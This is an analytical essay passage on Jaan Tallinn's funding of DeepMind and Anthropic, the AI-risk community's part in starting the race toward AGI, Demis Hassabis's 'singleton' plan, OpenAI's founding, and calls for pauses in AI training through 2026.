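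The argument that Tallinn's money displaced a worse investor's is weaker for Anthropic than for DeepMind. DeepMind already existed when he joined, but he played a part in Anthropic's creation by leading its first large round, and a lead investor gives others the confidence to follow. He may still have kept out a worse investor, since Anthropic's founders were well known and could very likely have found the money elsewhere.

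Tallinn told Semafor that he was of two minds about Anthropic, because a safety-focused company was a great thing to have but "this is proliferation", meaning one more competitor and a faster race. In 2026 he told Manifold that Hassabis had once planned to build up a comfortable lead in AI, then stop and use that lead to make the technology safe. Tallinn said this plan failed once OpenAI appeared, followed by Anthropic, xAI and others. By his account, then, Anthropic, whose first funding round he led, helped to defeat the safety plan of DeepMind, where he had been a board member.

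This time he turned down a seat on Anthropic's board because he thought it would be a conflict of interest and would interfere with his work with the Future of Life Institute. Instead he pressed the company to appoint Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of Yudkowsky's institute, because Muehlhauser shared his worries.

Tallinn's stake in Anthropic is far larger than any he had in DeepMind, but it has given him little control. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Anthropic did not sign it, saying that it does not sign petitions as a matter of policy. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic held back a model called Mythos, which Tallinn thought was the first serious case of a company restraining itself. When his host asked whether he had played a part, he said not directly. He explained that each shareholder had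 less influence as the company grew, and that things moved too fast to follow from outside San Francisco. "If any of the companies doesn't want to do a thing," he said, he didn't think he could make them.

So the argument for influence is weakest when an investor's money displaces the most of other people's. When money is scarce, a small investor can get a board seat, as Tallinn did at DeepMind, but his money partly adds to the company's funding instead of replacing someone else's. Once everybody wants to invest, his money does replace someone else's, but it buys him hardly any say. In 2026 Tallinn estimated spending on AI infrastructure at about $1 trillion a year, and no private fortune can displace much of that. Anthropic is also due to join the Nasdaq-100, a stock index, on 21 December 2026. Funds that track the index will then have to buy its shares with ordinary savers' money, which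 is much the kind of money he wanted to keep out.

### From "Plan A" to a moratorium

Speaking to Semafor in April 2023, a few weeks after the pause letter, Tallinn said of the strategy, "Plan A failed." He said people in the companies worried in private but publicly avoided any step that would deal with the problem. He still considered Anthropic the most safety-conscious of the companies he had seen, and credited it with delaying the release of its chatbot, Claude. But he was not sure that Anthropic, or anyone, should be building such systems, and he wanted governments to cap the computing power developers could use to train them.

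In his 2024 interview, Tallinn called the most advanced training experiments "completely reckless", yet he still explained his investments with the displacement argument he had used before he pronounced the plan a failure. The two positions are compatible if he thinks the investments did some good but not nearly enough. He came close to saying this in 2026, when he remarked that "sign uncertainties are everywhere", meaning that it is much easier to be sure of having an effect than to be sure the effect is good. He gave the example of safety research, some of which has helped companies build more capable AI.

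By then he had shifted his effort from the companies to the public. He said he had started by funding a few niche groups and trying to make the subject respectable in universities, and had then lobbied legislators, but had made little progress with the current American administration. Now he wanted to build enough public demand for rules that politicians would act. He no longer thought a single company could do much by stopping, because the others would keep racing without it.

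In early December 2026 he went further and told the BBC that training of new models should stop. *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training* (Dina, 2026) reports that he expects "extinction in the next few years" if people do not keep AI under control. He said AI's capabilities are growing exponentially because AI is helping to build more AI, and "that process needs to stop". According to *Jaan Tallinn warns AI could threaten humanity with extinction* (Daily Baltic, 2026), he would let people keep using existing models while they prepared to take the next steps more cautiously. *Skype co-founder fears human exctinction due to AI* (The Brussels Times, 2026) adds that he saw some progress, including the Trump administration's decision to block the public release of one of Anthropic's most advanced models.

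This is a broader demand than the 2023 letter, which asked for a six-month pause and covered only the most powerful systems. It also goes beyond what Anthropic was discussing that week. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, had just published an argument about which measurements a limit on AI progress should use.

Critics of such appeals say that the biggest developers want rules to protect their lead, or that talk of extinction advertises the product. Tallinn's financial interest makes the charge worth considering. *Anthropic Investor Jaan Tallinn Warns AI Could Cause Human Extinction Within Years* (Faisal, 2026) gives a reported value of about $18 billion for his Anthropic stake. That figure is rough, but it would make the stake worth more than 2,000 times what his DeepMind shares sold for. A ban on training new models, with the old ones still on sale, would protect Anthropic from new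 competitors. But it would also stop Anthropic from making the better models that investors are paying for, and Tallinn was praising a government for keeping one of those models off the market.

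## How the early ties shaped views of Hassabis and DeepMind

In the early 2010s, many of the people who feared AGI were content to let DeepMind build it. Scott Alexander (2023), in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, recalled that they most wanted to avoid a race. Because DeepMind was the first big AI company, the idea was to leave it alone while it went slowly, got everything right and avoided hype. Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog many of these people read, knew the mood well, though he dates DeepMind's lead to 2008, two years before the company existed.

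People in the AI-risk community had reasons to trust DeepMind. When the company was a year old, Legg had called AI his number one risk for the century. Tallinn, who funded research on AI risk, sat on the board. Mallaby told Yascha Mounk, in *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*, that Hassabis and Legg had met at a lecture about safety. When the founders sold to Google in 2014, they turned down a higher offer from Facebook and got Google to promise a board to oversee the safety of their technology.

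Nearly all of this evidence is about what the founders believed, and people who think a technology is dangerous can still build it quickly. After Tallinn left, only the safety board could have restrained the founders or Google.

### One laboratory, run by scientists

Hassabis hoped for something more ambitious than a board. Mallaby writes that Hassabis thought the best chance of safe AI lay in a "singleton", a single body that develops or controls the most powerful AI, so that there is no race. He imagined gathering elite scientists in a secluded research centre to work only on making superintelligence safe. Mallaby compares this to the Manhattan Project's secret camp in New Mexico and to the space station in the science-fiction novel *Ender's Game*. Hassabis identifies strongly with the novel's hero, a gifted boy who trains to save humanity from aliens.

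A good argument for a singleton, meaning one team with no rivals, is that it can stop when it finds a problem without losing its lead. But whoever runs it has enormous power, and everyone else has to trust them with it. After Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, everyone else had to trust Google as well.

The safety board might have made that easier. Musk hosted its only known meeting at SpaceX in August 2015. Google's leaders attended, as did Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn. According to Metz and colleagues, Suleyman warned that AI would destroy a great many jobs and that the public would blame Google. Musk agreed, but Page and Eric Schmidt, Google's chairman, thought the worry overblown. If Google's leaders would not accept a warning about unemployment, the board was unlikely to restrain them over the graver risk of extinction.

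Four months later Musk and Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, announced OpenAI, with Hoffman among its donors. Mallaby reports that Hassabis was furious. He had invited Musk and Hoffman in good faith, and he believed they had used what they heard about DeepMind's plans to double-cross him. Mallaby writes that for people who had hoped for a singleton, this was the Fall, the moment "when the serpent brought evil into the garden".

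The dates support part of Hassabis's complaint. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a 25 May 2015 email in which Altman told Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. So Musk had been discussing a rival laboratory for months when he met DeepMind's safety board. That was shabby treatment of Hassabis, but it also means Musk did not get the idea from the meeting.

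In the same email Altman suggested "a Manhattan Project for AI", which was also the model Hassabis had in mind. Altman wanted the technology to belong to the world, but a single project of this kind would put one group in control of it, and a second project would create a race between the two.

OpenAI's founders did not see Hassabis's plan as a safety measure. Windows Central's *OpenAI started as a "countervailing force" to Google* reports a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Hassabis planned to be an "AGI dictator". In September 2017, OpenAI founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever had already written to Musk that they shared his concern that Hassabis could create an AGI dictatorship. They added that they did not want to give Musk the chance to become a dictator either.

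Hassabis wanted scientists in charge, which most people would not call a dictatorship. But he would presumably have led them, and he could not prove to a suspicious rival that he would use the power well or give it up. Anyone who proposes a singleton faces this problem, however decent they are. Such a plan also requires the best researchers to accept one leader, and by 2015 several of them clearly preferred to lead.

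After the SpaceX meeting, the founders sought a legal structure that would give DeepMind more independence from Google. Mallaby describes considerable tension around 2017 between Hassabis and Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, who was more interested in the near term. Google ended talks about the structure in 2021 without agreeing to it.

### Musk changes sides

Musk had owned about 3% of DeepMind, and Hassabis was the first to suggest to him that dangerous machines could follow people to Mars. Musk turned against Hassabis in 2014, when DeepMind's founders rejected his bid for the company and chose Google. From then on, according to Mallaby, Musk denounced Hassabis as an evil genius, citing as evidence that Hassabis had once worked on *Evil Genius*, a computer game in which the player is a villain trying to take over the world.

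Musk had a more serious objection to Google. Late one night at a party, after some drinking, he and Page argued about whether AI might replace humanity, and Page called worrying about it "speciesist." Page had ultimate power over DeepMind, and Hassabis could not overrule him. If Page meant what he said, he did not share the main fear of DeepMind's founders. In February 2016, Musk wrote to his OpenAI colleagues that DeepMind was causing him extreme mental stress, and blamed its "one mind to rule the world" philosophy, an outsider's description of the singleton.

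Musk probably did not object to concentrated power in itself, though. He had tried to buy DeepMind himself, and he has since folded his own AI company, xAI, into a conglomerate worth more than a trillion dollars. His fear of AI probably came in part from Hassabis, but his hostility to Hassabis began when he lost the bidding. That hostility is weak evidence about whether DeepMind was careful.

### Did the community start the race?

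Some members of the AI-risk community hold the harsher opinion that people like them, who feared AGI, made it arrive sooner. Yudkowsky is the usual example. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* notes that he helped introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder, and that Altman called him "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. Altman made the remark in February 2023, when he also wrote that Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else and might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for it. Altman was surely teasing one of his fiercest critics, but he was in a position to know why he started OpenAI.

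Thiel also thought Yudkowsky had a lot of influence, and he came to dislike it. Keach Hagey, who wrote a 2025 biography of Altman, reports that Thiel warned Altman in late 2023 that Yudkowsky had "programmed" half the people at OpenAI to believe in the danger of AI.

*What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, lists other ways the AI-risk community helped AI companies. The Singularity Summit gave Hassabis and Legg the chance to pitch to Thiel. Academics from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute took jobs at DeepMind. Career advisers recommended jobs in AI, and Yudkowsky's institute made it possible to discuss AGI without embarrassment. In early 2015, Musk attended a conference on AI risk held by the institute that Tallinn had co-founded, and later that year he helped start OpenAI.

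In 2025 a LessWrong post accused Anthropic's leading researchers of having acted as "moderate accelerationists", people who worry about AI but speed it up anyway. The post cited the funding of DeepMind as part of the background. Tallinn replied that he had not taken part in the first round, but he conceded that criticism of his investments was fair under functional decision theory, under which people should choose as if they were also choosing for everyone who reasons the same way.

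The displacement argument, that somebody else will buy the shares if Tallinn refuses, has a gap because it considers only one investor at a time. An AI company may have serious trouble if every rich person with his worries refuses to invest and the engineers who share those worries refuse to join. Tallinn still thinks Anthropic would have found the money, and he is probably right about Anthropic.

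The charge is stronger for DeepMind. Hardly anyone else would have funded an AGI company in 2010, and Hassabis reached Thiel through Legg and Yudkowsky. Without them, DeepMind might have started later, or not at all. AGI itself would not necessarily have come much later, though. Hinton and his students had their breakthrough without DeepMind's help, and the large technology companies that bid for them would have built powerful neural networks anyway, though they might not have said for some years that they were aiming at AGI.

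Some people in the AI-risk community count DeepMind as a success. They argue that without it, the leading developer might have been a trading firm or a large technology company whose bosses had never thought about extinction. The argument is fair when applied to the founders but weaker when applied to the company, because DeepMind became part of a large technology company within four years.

Yudkowsky puts most of the blame on OpenAI. Big Think reports that he told the journalist Ezra Klein he realised on the day it launched "that humanity probably wasn't going to survive this". In a 2023 podcast interview, he said he had felt hopeful when Musk came to the conference on AI risk, because he thought powerful people might finally have noticed. "And what came out of that conference, well, was OpenAI," he said, and he called this nearly the worst possible way of doing anything.

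Yudkowsky objected to openness. He argued that nobody knew how to make a powerful AI safe, so an organisation that shared its methods with everybody would only help more people build a dangerous one. Musk had compared AI to summoning a demon, and in Yudkowsky's view his solution amounted to putting a summoning circle in every household. Yudkowsky thought Musk had chosen openness because his friends were calling him a Luddite.

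OpenAI gave up most of this openness within a few years, and the race went on. The existence of a second laboratory seems to have mattered more than what it published. If so, the order in which the two were founded hardly matters, and Musk would have done about as much harm by founding DeepMind to compete with an existing OpenAI. Yudkowsky also has a personal reason to date the disaster to 2015, since he had introduced DeepMind's founders to Thiel in 2010. Still, his account agrees with Alexander's that a single cautious laboratory was tolerable and that the race began with OpenAI. But Musk and Altman started OpenAI as a rival because DeepMind existed and had been sold to Google, so the people who helped DeepMind also contributed indirectly to OpenAI.

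### An outsider with the community's idea

Mallaby writes that Hassabis was "never part of the Singularity crowd", although he shared its belief in a singleton. The early history supports this, since it was Legg who had friends at the Singularity Institute, and Hassabis went to its summit mainly to meet Thiel. An unfriendly observer could say that Hassabis used the network to find a rich investor and then no longer needed it.

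That view is too cynical, given what Hassabis did later. By the time he met Musk he already had Thiel's money, and raising the danger of superintelligence over lunch was an unlikely way to flatter a possible investor. He let Tallinn join the board, and at the sale he gave up money to get conditions on how Google could use his work. If he had only borrowed the community's language, he would probably have dropped it when it began to cost him money.

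Yudkowsky's opinion of Hassabis falls between trust and contempt. In an online argument with a former colleague, Yudkowsky wrote that he thought Hassabis understood the problem better than many people, though he and Hassabis did not quite agree. The colleague remembered leaders of Yudkowsky's institute saying that DeepMind would not stop dangerous research even if given good reasons. Yudkowsky replied that he did not remember saying this and that it did not sound like him, but he admitted that his memory was bad. He thought he might instead have said that Hassabis lacked the power to stop Google's chief executive from "turning up the dial" on an AGI, or that DeepMind had hired many researchers who would protest if they could publish less. When the colleague described the occasion, Yudkowsky accepted that such a conversation could have happened. He thought even better of Legg, but did not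 have the impression that Legg was in charge.

He made these remarks as someone who knew the founders, and the early ties probably explain why he judged them as individuals. But his doubts concern Google's control and the researchers DeepMind hired. By late 2022 he had the impression that DeepMind, like Anthropic, had no plan for AGI, not even a secret one.

Mallaby is more sympathetic. His biography describes a Hassabis who wants to be both a pure scientist who surpasses Newton and Einstein and the Ender figure on whom humanity's survival depends. These ambitions often conflict. Joining Google helped his science by giving him computers and freeing him from fundraising, but it hurt his ambition to save humanity because he lost control. Mallaby returns several times to a remark by Hinton, who told the philosopher Nick Bostrom that he kept doing research he thought dangerous because "the prospect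 of discovery is too sweet".

This describes many people besides Hassabis. Mallaby told Mounk that each new laboratory, from DeepMind to OpenAI to Anthropic, began by promising to be safer than the last, in what he called "a competitive safety thing". He called their leaders schizophrenic, but added that they were an enlarged version of everybody else. People are both excited and frightened by technology, he said, and go ahead regardless, because otherwise "humans would still be living in caves".

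That is too lenient on them. Most people who accept a technological risk have not founded a company to create it, and most such risks do not threaten people who never agreed to them. Mallaby also leans towards the view that a race was inevitable, partly because of competition between the United States and China. But by his own account, Musk and Altman started OpenAI because they distrusted Google and Musk resented losing DeepMind, not because of China.

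### How DeepMind behaved once it had rivals

By 2023, people who worked on AI safety could judge DeepMind on more than a decade of conduct. That spring a LessWrong post, *Hooray for stepping out of the limelight*, praised the company for doing less since about 2016 to make AGI look exciting, which had probably weakened its own position. But the writer regretted that DeepMind had published Chinchilla, a 2022 paper on how to train better language models with the same computing power, and recommended that the company stop advancing AI's capabilities until researchers understood much better how to control them.

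Readers disagreed about how much restraint DeepMind had shown. One thought it had promoted Gato and its code-writing program AlphaCode quite heavily. Another suspected that it was quiet because it was falling behind. The best evidence for restraint came from a reader who said that DeepMind had surpassed GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, within the year and then kept quiet about it for another year. A company that wanted attention would have announced this at once. But Mallaby's explanation for DeepMind's slowness with language models suggests that some of what looked like caution was a scientific mistake. Hassabis and his colleagues looked down on OpenAI's work as brute force, and around 2019 they underestimated how much the models would improve as they grew.

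The quiet period ended when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. "This is wartime," Hassabis told Mallaby some months later, adding that OpenAI and Microsoft had parked their tanks on the lawn. Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, and put Hassabis in charge. Using "strike teams", a method from his years in video games, he moved researchers onto shared code with definite goals. Within two and a half years, Google's Gemini models were beating OpenAI's on benchmarks, according to TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026).

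Hassabis has mixed feelings about it. TBPN Digest also reports that he told Mallaby he was succeeding as an AI inventor "while failing". In June 2026, at an event hosted by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), he described the "most ferocious competitive environment" in history. He worried about a "race to the bottom" among the leading laboratories and asked for regulation quick enough to keep up with them.

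Hassabis has kept parts of the singleton idea. In a 2022 podcast he talked of pausing development as AGI came near and assembling top scientists, like the superheroes in *The Avengers*, to prove things about the systems mathematically. He has also long argued for an international body, modelled on the European physics laboratory CERN, that would set AI policies for national governments to enforce. This proposal is less open to the old complaint about dictatorship than a secluded centre under his leadership would have been, but it needs the agreement of governments that distrust one another.

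More than 30,000 people eventually signed the 2023 pause letter. More of the early signatories worked at DeepMind than at any other leading laboratory, but none of DeepMind's leaders signed. By 2026 Hassabis had moved closer to the signatories' position. That March, a campaign called StopTheRace.ai planned a protest outside the offices of the big AI companies to demand that each promise to stop its research if all the others did. The organisers excluded Google DeepMind because Hassabis had informally agreed to something like this in principle, according to an announcement that Scene Wiki's *Demis Hassabis* reproduces. Anthropic had expressed interest, but its new safety policy did not explicitly commit to such a pause.

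The organisers were rewarding Hassabis for a recent statement that requires nothing of him until every competitor agrees to it. In 2014 people trusted him largely because of his co-founder and his other associates. By 2026 he could regain some of that trust by saying what he would do if his rivals stopped.
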